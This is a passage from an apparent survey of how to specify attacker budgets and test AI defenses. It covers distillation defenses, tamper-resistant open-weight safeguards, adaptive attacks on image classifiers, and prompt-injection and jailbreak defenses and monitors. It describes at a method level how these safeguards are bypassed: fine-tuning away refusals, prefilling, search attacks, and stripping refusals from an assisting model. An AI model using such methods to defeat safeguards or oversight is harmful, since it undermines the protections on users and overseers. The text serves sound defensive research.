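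Antidistillation sampling, which Savani and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a defense against this. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing at random but favoring the tokens it considers probable. The defense shifts the choice toward tokens that would make a student worse if it trained on them. To find those tokens, the defender takes a small model as a stand-in for the student and makes two slightly altered versions, one nudged toward doing worse at the task and one nudged equally far toward doing better. A token gets a bonus if the worse version considers it more probable than the better version does. The defended teacher then picks token *y* with a probability proportional to

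exp( log *p*(*y*) / *τ* + *λ* · Δ(*y*) )

Here *p*(*y*) is the teacher's ordinary probability for the token, *τ* controls how random its choices are, Δ(*y*) is the bonus (negative for tokens that the better version is more likely to choose), and *λ* is the strength of the defense. The defense is off at *λ* = 0. Raising *λ* hurts the student more but also worsens the answers that paying customers receive.

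Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, argue that nobody can say whether such a defense works until they have specified three things about the attacker:

- the query budget *Q*, which is the total number of calls to the teacher;
- the data budget *D*, which is the number of different prompts the attacker has;
- the interface profile *P*, which covers what the attacker can send, what the provider does to an answer before returning it, and what comes back besides the text.

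Earlier evaluations asked each question once, which implicitly set *Q* equal to *D*. But the two budgets differ, because coming up with new questions that draw out useful reasoning takes work, while repeating an old question takes one more call. Libon and colleagues put no limit on what the attacker does on their own computers, including training the student, because the provider has no control over it.

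They tested antidistillation sampling with the original paper's models and data. The data budget was 5,231 math word problems. The teacher was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, and the student was Llama-3.2-3B. They focused on five strengths of the defense at which the teacher still solved at least 70% of the problems, since customers would be unlikely to pay for a less accurate model. Under the original evaluation, the defense did well in this range. When the teacher's accuracy fell by about 20%, the student's fell by about 40%, which left the student worse than if it had never trained on the teacher's answers.

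Libon and colleagues then made the attacker slightly more capable, one change at a time. The defended answers often end in long runs of repeated nonsense, so they first deleted the repetitions before training the student. This took no extra queries or knowledge of the defense, and it raised the student above its untrained level at all five defense strengths. Next they let the attacker ask again about problems the teacher had got wrong. With total calls held at 5,231, this made little difference, because every repeated question meant skipping a new one. When they doubled the number of calls, the student recovered almost completely at the three lowest strengths.

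Finally, Libon and colleagues tested a feature, offered by some providers, that lets a customer supply the beginning of the model's answer. They supplied the same first word for every problem. The student gained about five more percentage points at each query budget, and at the larger budgets it recovered almost completely at all five strengths. Fixing the first word makes the teacher's next words more predictable, which leaves the defense less room to change them. DeepSeek offers this feature, while Anthropic removed it from its Claude models starting with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The same defense could therefore protect one company's models less than another's.

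The experiment covers one defense, small models and one kind of problem. It also favors the attacker by assuming they can tell which questions the teacher got wrong and ask those again. This is easy for benchmark problems with known solutions but harder for essays or legal advice. These limits don't weaken the main finding that a defense can go from apparently effective to nearly useless when only the query budget changes.

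### A budget derived from honest users

Authors still have to choose a value for *Q*. Libon and colleagues suggest deriving it from the harm the defense does to honest customers. Customers who get a wrong answer will ask again, so a provider has no reason to assume that an attacker will ask only once. The "matched-utility budget" is *D* multiplied by the average number of calls an honest user needs to get a correct answer.

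Suppose the defended teacher has a 70% chance of answering any given problem correctly. A user needs 1/0.7, or 1.43, calls on average to get a correct answer, so an attacker with 5,231 problems gets about 7,470 calls. If the teacher is instead right 95% of the time on half of the problems and 45% of the time on the other half, its average accuracy is still 70%, but a user needs (1/0.95 + 1/0.45)/2, or 1.64, calls on average, and the attacker gets about 8,570. A provider that knows only the teacher's average accuracy will therefore set the call budget too low.

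Libon and colleagues' own figures are also too low, because they averaged only over problems that the teacher solved within 16 tries. This left out the hardest problems, which were fewer than 10% of the total at the five strengths they focused on. Even so, at the higher strengths, the matched-utility budget was enough for the student to recover almost completely. A stronger defense forces customers to ask more often, which justifies a larger budget for the attacker.

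The argument settles how many times an attacker may repeat a question, but not how many different questions they may ask. Honest customers may well ask something twice, but very few will submit 5,231 different math problems, and a provider could watch for accounts that do. This monitoring is a separate defense. A threat model that relies on it should include it as a cap on *Q* or *D*, with some evidence that attackers can't get around the cap by opening more accounts.

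### Retraining open-weight models

An attacker who has downloaded a model can query it as often as their hardware allows and can also change it. Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on new examples, can remove its refusals or restore knowledge the developer tried to erase. Researchers who build defenses against fine-tuning usually measure the attacker's resources in training steps. In each step, the software runs the model on a batch of examples and adjusts its parameters once.

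The number of steps an attacker can take is hard to interpret without the batch size. A thousand steps with 64 examples each use twice as much data as a thousand steps with 32. The kind of data and the number of times the attacker can start over also matter.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, compare a good claim about such a defense to the rating of a safe. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe will withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating specifies the attacker's skill, equipment and time, and it doesn't cover a week-long attack with a cutting torch. Claiming instead that a defense holds against any change an attacker could make to the parameters would require testing it against every such change.

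Qi and colleagues examined two defenses whose developers had stated limits of this sort. The RepNoise team reported that their model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Tamirisa and colleagues designed TAR to keep a model from relearning dangerous knowledge for up to 5,000 fine-tuning steps. Their paper, *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), called TAR the first method to prove robust under the rigorous testing it considered.

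Qi and colleagues reran attacks from the original papers with the original code and settings, but ran each one five times with different random seeds. For RepNoise, changing the seed meant shuffling the order of the training examples. At two of the three learning rates tested, the most harmful of the five runs was about as harmful as the same attack on an undefended model. For TAR, they used a multiple-choice test of weapons-related biology knowledge, on which guessing scores 25%. The original paper had reported that two of three attacks failed completely and the third reached about 45%. In the reruns, the best of five runs scored above 60% for all three attacks, close to the model's score before the defense.

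The originally reported numbers were within the range of the reruns, so they weren't misreported. But the original tests in effect measured the defense against an attacker who runs each attack once and then gives up. Five runs cost five times as much as one, which would hardly stop an attacker who could afford the first.

Averaging test results can hide a similar problem. Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR against 28 attacks and reported the average as their main result. Twenty of the attacks used the same fine-tuning method on the same data with different settings. Only two used a method that needs less computing power and trains a small number of added parameters. Both teams found that this method broke the defense, but two results barely affect an average of 28. An attacker would pick the method that works, so a claim about security should start from the worst result.

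Counting only harmful training data can mislead too. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the RepNoise model on just 100 harmless examples, and it largely went back to answering harmful questions. An attacker who can use harmless data needs to gather much less than one who has to collect thousands of harmful examples.

### What 10,000 steps cost

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent models from learning about dual-use biology by filtering texts on it out of the training data. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on the filtered data. These models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, more than ten times what the earlier defenses in the comparison could withstand. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid one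 of the earlier defenses.

The paper reports enough detail to convert the attack's 10,000 steps into tokens, processor time and money. Each step covered 16 passages of 2,048 tokens, or roughly 33,000 tokens. The whole attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors, or 34 processor-hours, which would cost $136 if renting one processor cost $4 an hour. The result is a real advance on earlier work, but "10,000 steps" sounds much more forbidding than "$136". O'Brien and colleagues used that much computing without breaking the defense, which doesn't show what $1,000 worth would do.

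They did find an attack that takes fewer resources. The filtered models could use dangerous information when given the relevant document, and none of the defenses they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied documents. They point out that an attacker who already has the right documents may gain little from the model, because the attacker could read them directly. How much that matters depends on whether the attacker lacks the information or needs help understanding it.

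Later work has mostly widened the range of attacks. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gave the attacker 40 trials for each of nine attacks, or up to 360 trials per model, with software choosing new settings from one trial to the next. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general ability, because a model that complies with every request but has lost its abilities is of little use. At least one attack succeeded against each of the 21 models tested, including five with added defenses. The tests measured whether a model refuses, so they don't overturn O'Brien and colleagues' result about what a model knows.

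Hossain and colleagues also cite a review by Casper and colleagues that compared defenders' claims with tests by other researchers. Papers that introduce a defense often report that it resists thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but when others attack the same kinds of defense, the best resist several hundred.

Steps may also be the wrong unit. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, got harmful answers from models with two such defenses, including TAR, using attacks that needed few resources and no retraining. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a paper presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, similarly argues that resistance to harmful retraining is an incomplete measure for models that people run on their own machines. A defense that withstands 10,000 steps of retraining offers little protection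 if the attacker doesn't need to retrain the model. Researchers who measure resources in steps should therefore say that their claim covers only attackers who retrain.

### Unlimited computing power or a realistic bill

Researchers disagree about whether a test should limit the attacker's resources. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) give the attacker a large amount of computing power in every threat model. They say they want to know whether a defense works, not how hard it is to break. They report breaking all 12 defenses they examined under these conditions.

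Nasr and colleagues don't dismiss defenses that rely on the amount of computation an attack needs, since all practical encryption does. But no amount of existing hardware can break good encryption. If a cluster of graphics processors can break a defense in 24 hours, they don't count it as secure, because it has only made the attacker pay for computing time. By their standard, 17 hours on two processors is a modest test, and passing it is only weak evidence that a defense is secure.

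Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) start from the attacker's budget in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. The title refers to the calculation that white-box attacks use to find a damaging change to an input. They argue that attackers and defenders both weigh costs against benefits, so every threat model must estimate the costs on both sides. An attack that costs more than it earns is unlikely to happen, and a company shouldn't pay much to prevent it.

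Apruzzese and colleagues got their evidence about real attackers from a security company whose software looks for phishing pages, which imitate the login page of a bank or a shop. In July 2022 the software marked 9,174 pages as uncertain and passed them on for people to check. Apruzzese and colleagues went through about 4,600 of them until they had found 100 that might have been designed to fool the image classifiers. The tricks were simple, and nothing suggested that the phishers had used calculations to design them. They had blurred, cropped or stretched a logo, changed the style of the company's name, or left the name out.

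However, the sample contains only pages that left the software uncertain, so it excludes any attack good enough to convince the software that a page was harmless. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be sure how attackers made the pages they saw, but the missing pages are a bigger problem for the claim that real attackers keep to simple methods. The study does show that simple methods were often good enough to cause trouble, which is reason enough to test against them.

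They also reviewed all 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning systems from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 27% never mentioned cost. Another 57% included an attempt to measure it, but often left out human effort. Only 20% included experiments on a real system. Image data appeared in 63%, while 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion. The review predates most research on jailbreaks and prompt injection, so the percentages are weak evidence about papers published today. But it is still easy to find papers that leave out human effort, because they report query counts or training steps, which don't measure it.

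A contest shows how misleading a query count can be. In 2021, contestants had six weeks to alter ten phishing pages so that they would get past seven detectors, with ties going to whoever had used the fewest queries. Four teams got every page past every detector:

| Place | Queries | What is known of the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 320 | Two specialists, who finished on day 42 |
| 2nd | 343 | Not described |
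| 3rd | 608 | One person, who finished on day 12 |
| 4th | 9,982 | Automated, probably with little human work |

The winners' attack used the fewest queries, and the fourth team's used about 30 times as many. Ranking the teams by working time may well reverse that order. Calendar days are not a reliable measure of effort either, since the winners deliberately waited to see how their rivals were doing. Apruzzese and colleagues suggest estimating human effort from the time it takes to write an attack's code, which they admit is imperfect.

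How easily an attacker can make queries depends on the system under attack. Apruzzese and colleagues describe how Facebook filters spam in four layers, the first of which checks for automated traffic. An attack that needs thousands of rapid queries would fail there before the attacker learned anything about the model that classifies the content. The 9,982 queries that the fourth team made so easily might have been impossible on Facebook.

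### Matching the budget to the claim

The disagreement is narrower than the two papers' titles suggest. Apruzzese and colleagues say that researchers may properly assume attackers with perfect knowledge who can break any system, but that companies can't use that assumption to set priorities. Nasr and colleagues would like research on how cheaply attackers can carry out strong attacks.

An invented example shows how a defense can pass one standard and fail the other. Suppose a scammer earns $50 from each success and spends 50 cents on each attempt. If 2% of attempts succeed, each attempt brings in $1 on average, twice what it costs. A defense that cuts the success rate to 0.5% reduces that average to 25 cents, so the scammer loses money and has a reason to stop. But an attacker who doesn't mind the expense would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 500 independent attempts. Nasr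 and colleagues would call this defense broken, and they would be right about determined attackers, but a payments company would still be glad to have it.

If success means instructions for a weapon instead of $50, the calculation no longer helps, because the attacker may not care about profit and a single success may be all they need. Others can also reuse the result. Whoever strips the safeguards from an open-weight model can post the altered copy online, and everyone who downloads it benefits without repeating the work. The same is true of a jailbreak that works for many people. In these cases, the relevant budget is that of the best-equipped person who might try the attack and might share the result, and it is sensible to assume that this person has ample computing power.

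An unqualified claim that a defense "prevents" an attack puts no limit on the attacker's spending, so a test with a small budget can't support it. To support a claim that a defense makes attacks more expensive, researchers have to attack the system with and without the defense until both attacks succeed, then compare the costs. If they stop at a fixed budget without succeeding, they have only a lower limit on the cost of a successful attack, and only for the attacks they tried.

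Cost claims also go out of date. Hardware gets cheaper, researchers find faster methods, and later attackers can use public tools instead of writing their own. Readers can apply current prices if a paper gives the number of queries, the processor-hours and the hours of human work, but not if it gives only a dollar figure or a phrase such as "computationally expensive".

### Skill when AI agents do the work

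Human skill is the hardest resource to quantify, and researchers have often assumed that attackers lack it without saying so. A defense may seem safe because breaking it would take someone who knows how to train models, and few criminals do. This is a weak assumption because AI agents can supply that skill.

In Bayoumi and colleagues' attack, a freely available 7-billion-parameter model wrote the jailbreaks from a description of the goal, taking about four minutes per request on a single consumer graphics card. The result shows that attackers no longer need much skill at phrasing jailbreaks for small models like the ones tested. It doesn't show that the same setup would work against a leading commercial chatbot. Hossain and colleagues' automated search similarly reduces the experience needed to choose good settings for retraining.

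*tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes more generally that if an attacker has a model that can help with the engineering needed to get around a safeguard, tamper resistance depends largely on how much that work costs. The attacker no longer has to know how to do the work and only has to pay for the computing. Estimates of human effort based on how long an attack's code took to write also become unreliable, since an agent may write the code in an afternoon.

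An agent can't fully replace an attacker's own skill. Nasr and colleagues, like Schwinn and colleagues, still rated people above automated attacks in 2025, but that may not last. An agent also needs some way to tell whether an attempt has worked. In the phishing contest it had one, because the detectors returned a probability for every page. A novice who asks for dangerous laboratory instructions may not know whether the answer is correct, and an agent that can't run the experiment may not know either. It is therefore safer to assume that an attacker lacks expertise in physical work, such as laboratory experiments, than expertise in programming or machine learning.

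The attacker also needs an AI assistant that won't refuse the work. Bayoumi and colleagues chose their attacking model partly because it refused such work less often than the models it was attacking. Many commercial models would refuse, but an attacker can download an open-weight model and remove its refusals. An author who assumes an unskilled attacker should therefore specify which model that attacker can use, with or without its safeguards, and for how many hours or calls. A defense that stops a novice with a web browser may not slow down a novice with a capable agent running for a week at all.

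## Testing a defense against the attacker it names

If researchers claim that a defense stops attackers who know about it, they have to test it against such attackers. Attacks that predate the defense don't meet this requirement, because their creators knew nothing about it.

Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one created after the developers have completely specified the defense, by an attacker who uses knowledge of how it works and is limited only by the threat model. If the developers then change the defense, they need a new attack that takes the change into account, because the earlier attack predates the revised defense.

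*Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) gives a small example from privacy research, in which an attacker tries to work out whether particular data went into training. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1. One defense removes selected tokens that give the data away. It cut the score of an attacker who didn't know about it to 0.548, but attackers who knew about it scored up to 0.694 by using other signs of the same data that the defense had left in place.

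### Breaks inside and outside the threat model

Whether an attack refutes a claim depends on the threat model. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) states its threat model more fully than most papers do. Its defense trains a model to ignore instructions that an attacker has planted in the data it reads. The attacker knows the user's request, the rest of the data and the format in which the software passes both to the model. They can't change any of these, but they can add text to the data. They can query the model but can't see its parameters. The user is honest, so jailbreaks are out of scope.

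If someone plants text in an email and gets the agent to carry out the planted task far more often than Chen and colleagues report, that break is inside the threat model and shows that their claim is false. A user jailbreaking the same model is outside the threat model, so it doesn't contradict the claim, though a company that had hoped the defense would also stop jailbreaks would still want to know about it.

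An attack that used the model's parameters would also be outside the threat model, but Chen and colleagues released the parameters, so anyone attacking a product that runs the released model has them. They exclude these attacks on the grounds that the resulting text is unreadable and a simple filter can catch it. They may be right, but then the filter is part of the defense, and the main claim should cover the model and the filter together. They do report improved resistance to two white-box attacks in an appendix.

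Some defenses have not been broken, but were tested against weaker attackers than their papers claim to stop. A paper might claim that its defense stops attackers who know how it works, but test it only with prompts that predate it. The defense may be sound, but the paper gives little reason to think so. Carlini and colleagues call resistance to non-adaptive attacks necessary but not sufficient.

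Critics can confuse these findings as easily as authors can. Athalye and colleagues attacked each defense within the threat model its paper stated, and they ask critics who use a different one to say so. Their example of a testable claim is 90% accuracy against an attacker who has full white-box access and may change each pixel by at most 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Image classifiers, 2018 to 2020

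Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, whose developers claimed white-box robustness without mathematical proof. Seven relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients, which disrupt the calculation that white-box attackers use to find a damaging change without eliminating such changes. The researchers broke six of the seven completely and one partially, staying within each defense's original threat model.

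One of the seven defenses rewrites the brightness of each pixel as a row of ones and zeros. Its developers combined it with adversarial training, which means training a model on attacked inputs, and reported 80% accuracy under white-box attack. But in their own black-box test, which used images prepared on a different model, accuracy fell to 67%. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so if the black-box attack lowers accuracy more, something is wrong with the white-box attack. Athalye and colleagues fixed the white-box attack, and accuracy fell to 30%. Adversarial training alone gave about 50%.

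Another defense's developers had dismissed a stronger attack as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues found a practical way to attack across all the defense's random choices, which reduced its accuracy from 32.8% to zero. Both defenses whose claims held up used adversarial training, and one claimed only about 16% accuracy under attack.

By 2020, nearly all new defenses came with an adaptive test, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined whether these tests were adequate. They picked 13 defenses from three leading conferences and circumvented all of them, cutting accuracy well below the published figures. Almost all 13 teams had run adaptive attacks of their own. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defense without adapting it to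 the new one.

Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers. They wrote to all the developers before publishing. One team never replied, and all the others acknowledged that the attacks worked. Tramèr and colleagues chose the 13 defenses to illustrate different ideas, so the result isn't a failure rate for the whole field. They claim only that the original tests hadn't shown the ideas behind the defenses to be useful, not that those ideas are worthless.

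They concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". A year later, *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) presented software that assembles attacks from parts of earlier ones. In tests on 24 defenses, it clearly beat the best standard tool on 10 and did about as well or better on the rest. The software automates some of the work, but a person still has to supply any ideas that aren't among those parts.

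Image defenses that survive adaptive tests still have serious drawbacks, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026). Adversarial training remains robust but scales poorly to large models, lowers accuracy on ordinary images and doesn't carry over to other threat models. Certified defenses come with a proof, but it typically covers only the smallest of the changes that a person would fail to notice.

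### Twelve language model defenses

When researchers began testing defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most went back to using fixed lists of old prompts. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues judged this practice worse than the state of image research ten years earlier, and tested 12 published defenses to show what such lists miss.

Nasr and colleagues used four families of attack. Gradient attacks use the model's parameters to calculate changes to the input. Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding it for prompts that come closer to success. In a search attack, a language model repeatedly rewrites the most promising attempts so far. The human attacks came from an online contest with $20,000 in prizes, which more than 500 people entered. The researchers chose the attacks they thought most likely to work against each defense, so no defense faced all four.

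| Defense | How it works | Success of the best automated attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off trusted text from untrusted text | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds a safety prompt tuned against known jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | Every case tested |
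| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate detectors that screen text | 90% or more |
| PIGuard | Separate detector that screens text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether a text distracts a model from repeating a secret | Every case tested |
| MELON | Reruns the agent without the user's request and compares its actions | 95% |

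Developers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defenses. On AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated office tasks, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the two prompting defenses, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. The search attack succeeded against each of them more than 95% of the time.

Even the 1% rate overstates Spotlighting's effect, because it comes from adding Spotlighting to Meta-SecAlign, which already had its own defense and a rate of 5%. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, an ordinary commercial model, the fixed attacks succeeded 28% of the time with Spotlighting and 30% without it. On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attacks never succeeded, even with no added defense, so a useless defense would have scored perfectly against them. The search attack succeeded on that model 75% of the time.

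With Llama-3.3 70B as the agent, the search attack on MELON succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the defense and 95% when the attacker knew exactly how it worked. Hiding the method therefore lowered the success rate by about 19 percentage points, but a designer who follows Kerckhoffs's principle can't count on that reduction.

People in the contest did better than the search attack when Nasr and colleagues compared the two on 29 scenarios, each a combination of a task, a model and a defense. At least one participant succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% with up to 800 queries per scenario. The best single participant succeeded in 75%. Most submissions still failed, and in the MELON challenges no more than 2.4% succeeded on any model. The success rate per submission therefore makes these defenses look strong, even though participants broke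 them in every scenario.

The study has several limits:

- Nasr and colleagues followed each defense's original test, so the figures aren't comparable across defenses. The 100% for Circuit Breakers counts jailbreaks and the 71% for PIGuard counts hijacked agents, which doesn't make PIGuard the better defense.
- The search attack received each detector's confidence score. A developer whose stated attacker sees only "blocked" or "allowed" could call that a break outside the threat model. The contest weakens this objection, because participants didn't know that a defense might be present and still won.
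- They skipped defenses such as CaMeL, in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text. The attack was bound to fail in most of the chosen tasks, because planted text can't change a finished plan. The 12 therefore leave out one of the more promising approaches, although it suits fewer tasks.
- GPT-5 Mini held out better than the other models, with search success between 47% and 81% depending on the defense. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would raise those rates, but they didn't test this.

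Other groups have found similar weaknesses. According to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), Zhan and colleagues had already bypassed eight prompt-injection defenses in 2025, each more than half the time. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) reports that Schwinn and Geisler reached a 100% success rate against Circuit Breakers by making three changes to the attack its developers had used. But the exact rates don't transfer to other setups. *Learning to Inject* (2026) ran the search method of Nasr and colleagues as a baseline in its own setup, where the method succeeded only 40% and 35% of the time.

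### Replies and newer defenses

The most informative reply is *SecPO*, which Sizhe Chen and David Wagner wrote with a group that includes one of Nasr's co-authors. Chen and Wagner had helped develop two of the broken defenses, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign. They accept that adaptive attacks succeed against Meta-SecAlign more than 95% of the time, and they give two reasons.

The developers had trained the earlier model only on weak, fixed attacks. Their training also kept it close to the undefended original, which is a bad guide to how a model should respond to an attack. The new method instead steers the model toward the answer the original would have given without the planted text. The developers can find that answer during training because they planted the text themselves. They also train on much stronger attacks, each the best of 240 attempts.

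Chen and colleagues then ran the search attack of Nasr and colleagues against both defenses, with 800 attempts at each task. It succeeded on 78.8% of tasks against Meta-SecAlign and 8.8% against the new defense. Across three leading adaptive attacks, the highest success rate against the new defense was 13.3%. The new defense did much better against the kind of attack that beat the old one, and ordinary performance barely changed. But its developers ran these tests themselves, and Meta-SecAlign also did well in its own developers' tests.

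Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *SecOPD*, report similar progress with a different training method from the same research group. Their results also show how little the word "adaptive" specifies. Several teams have applied the Meta-SecAlign method to different models and attacked the result:

| Source | Model | Attack | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Qwen3.6-27B | Fixed attacks | 28.9% |
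| Peng and colleagues | Qwen3.6-27B | Basic adaptive attack | 5.5% |
| Peng and colleagues | Qwen3.6-27B | Attacker trained against this model | 94.0% |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Six adaptive attacks, average | 12.5% |
| He and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Six adaptive attacks, average | 5.0% |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen3.6-27B | Search, 800 attempts per task | 78.8% |
| Nasr and colleagues | Llama-3.3 70B | Search, up to 800 queries | 96% |

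In tests by Peng and colleagues, the basic adaptive attack succeeded less often than the fixed ones. The attack that reached 94.0% comes from *PISmith* (2026) and trains a separate attacking model for each target. Against their new defense, it had an attack success rate of 9.0%. Researchers who ran only the basic adaptive attack could have reported 5.5% for Meta-SecAlign and called the test adaptive.

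He and colleagues report the lowest attack success rates for their own defense, 2.92% and 3.75% on the same two small models. However, their six attacks succeeded only about 32% and 14% of the time when the models had no defense at all. Nasr and colleagues' search attack succeeded at least 75% of the time on undefended models. A low success rate is stronger evidence for a defense when the same attack often succeeds without it. *DefenseComposer* (2026) reports a 0% attack success rate for an undefended model that completed only 2 of 40 ordinary tasks. A model that can't use its tools can't carry out the attacker's task either.

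An adaptive attack can also be weaker than the static one it replaces. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, tested Progent, a defense that checks an agent's every tool call against a set of rules. Ordinary software does the checking, but a language model writes the rules. The researchers wrote an attack to persuade that model to loosen the rules. On a small open-weight agent, the static attack succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it, while the adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time. The researchers suspect that disguising the planted instruction also made the agent less likely to follow it.

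An attacker who knows the defense can go back to the standard attack, so 2.6% can't be the rate for that attacker. Athalye and colleagues recommend running many attacks and counting the most effective one for each input. Under that rule, the rate for Progent would be at least 4.2%. Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a company that builds security tools on the same principle, acknowledge that one weak attack on one weak model can't establish that Progent is robust. Progent also cut the share of user tasks completed under attack from about 45% to 27%.

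*Origin Is All You Need* (2026) describes a defense that labels every piece of text by its source and builds the labels into the model. The defense cut the success rates of two white-box attacks from about half to 1.44% and 0.87%. But both attacks came from earlier work, and reusing such attacks unchanged is the mistake Tramèr and colleagues often found. The paper argues that an attacker can't change a text's label and so has no gradient to follow. But an attacker doesn't need to change the label if text labeled as untrusted can still influence the model. After the experience of 2018, the lack of a useful gradient is a reason to try other attacks.

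A lack of specialist help is becoming a poor reason for testing a defense weakly. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents received a library of more than 30 attack methods and improved on them without supervision. The best resulting attack made a 70-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign model print a set word every time, compared with 82% of the time for the best earlier automated method. *Claudini* proposes this kind of automated research as the minimum for testing a defense. That seems reasonable for white-box claims, since the agents worked in a white-box setting. The agents mostly recombined known methods and did much worse without the library, so a defense that withstands them may still fail against a new kind of attack.

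### Raising costs and adding layers

Defenders can reasonably object that few security measures stop every attacker. A defense may still be worth having if it makes attacks harder or catches some of what other defenses miss. Nasr and colleagues themselves call detectors limited but useful, because detectors block unsophisticated attackers and are easy to install.

Their detailed results allow a rough test of both arguments. Meta-SecAlign is Llama-3.3 70B with extra training, so comparing the two models shows what that training adds, with or without a detector.

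| Detector | Model | Attack success | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Llama-3.3 70B | 100% | 14 |
| None | Meta-SecAlign | 96% | 37 |
| PIGuard | Llama-3.3 70B | 61% | 45 |
| PIGuard | Meta-SecAlign | 64% | 93 |
| Model Armor | Llama-3.3 70B | 82% | 22 |
| Model Armor | Meta-SecAlign | 82% | 70 |

With either detector in place, Meta-SecAlign's extra training made no clear difference to how many scenarios the attacker eventually broke, but it doubled or tripled the median number of queries needed. The medians leave out scenarios that the attacker never broke, so they understate the number of queries an attack takes. Even so, an increase from 45 queries to 93 would hardly slow down a scripted attack.

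Some broken defenses don't increase the number of queries an attacker needs. Adding Spotlighting to Llama-3.3 70B left the median at 14. PIGuard did better, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks that Llama completed from 57% to 31%, so some of its apparent strength may come from blocking text indiscriminately.

Layered defenses are often justified by multiplying their miss rates. If each of two detectors misses 10% of attacks and their mistakes are independent, the pair misses 1%. That figure may be right for attacks not designed to pass both detectors. But an adaptive attacker searches for texts that both miss, and the 1% figure doesn't measure how hard those are to find. Athalye and colleagues noted in 2018 that combinations of image defenses were usually not much stronger than their strongest part.

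*Beyond Pattern Matching* makes a better case for layers that work by different mechanisms, especially if they depend on something the attacker can't easily change, such as where a text came from. An attacker then has to solve several different problems with the same text. This is plausible, but testing each layer separately can't confirm it. Researchers need to test against an attacker who targets the whole system at once.

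Authors who defend a partial measure on these grounds have to give readers enough information to check the claim. If they claim that the measure increases the resources an attack takes, they need to name the attacker who would give up and compare those resources with and without the defense. If they claim that it works as one of several layers, they need to report results for each layer alone and for the full combination, under an attack aimed at the combination. They should also say what the attacker learns when one layer blocks an attempt, because an attacker who can tell which layer blocked it can work on them one at a time. Both claims need a figure for performance on ordinary tasks.

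A fixed list of old jailbreaks is the right test for a defense such as AlcaTRAz, whose developers say their results apply only to people who copy old jailbreaks.

### Proved and measured claims

Some claims can rest on proof instead of failed attacks. In *Composable Trust for Language Models*, Shkolnikov (2026) separates what he can prove about a system from what he can only measure, and reports the two differently.

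His system gives every input a trust rank according to where it came from. The operator's instructions rank highest, followed by the user's request, then documents, then web pages. A monitor, which is ordinary program code outside the model, chooses the task from the highest-ranked instruction. When the system combines several inputs, the result takes the lowest rank among them. The monitor allows an action only if everything that controls it ranks high enough. If a web page contains an instruction to email a file to a stranger, the model may follow it and propose the email, but the monitor will block the email because the instruction came from the web.

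Shkolnikov claims that no untrusted input can change the task or authorize an action. Because there are only a few ranks, a computer could check every arrangement of inputs up to a certain size. It checked 8,729 and found no exception. The result extends to longer chains because taking the lowest rank never raises a rank, however many times the system repeats it.

He also tried 12 attacks to get an action past the monitor, and all failed. On their own, 12 failures would be weak evidence, since an attack that works 22% of the time would fail 12 times in a row about 5% of the time. The proof covers attacks nobody has tried, and it doesn't depend on how the model behaves.

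Shkolnikov calls the guarantee unconditional, but it holds only if the four parts he lists are trustworthy: the operator, whatever assigns the ranks, the monitor, and the component that carries out actions. Narisetty and colleagues identify rank assignment as a weak spot in all such systems. If a user pastes an attacker's text into their own request, that text may get the user's rank, and the monitor would then apply its rules correctly to the wrong label.

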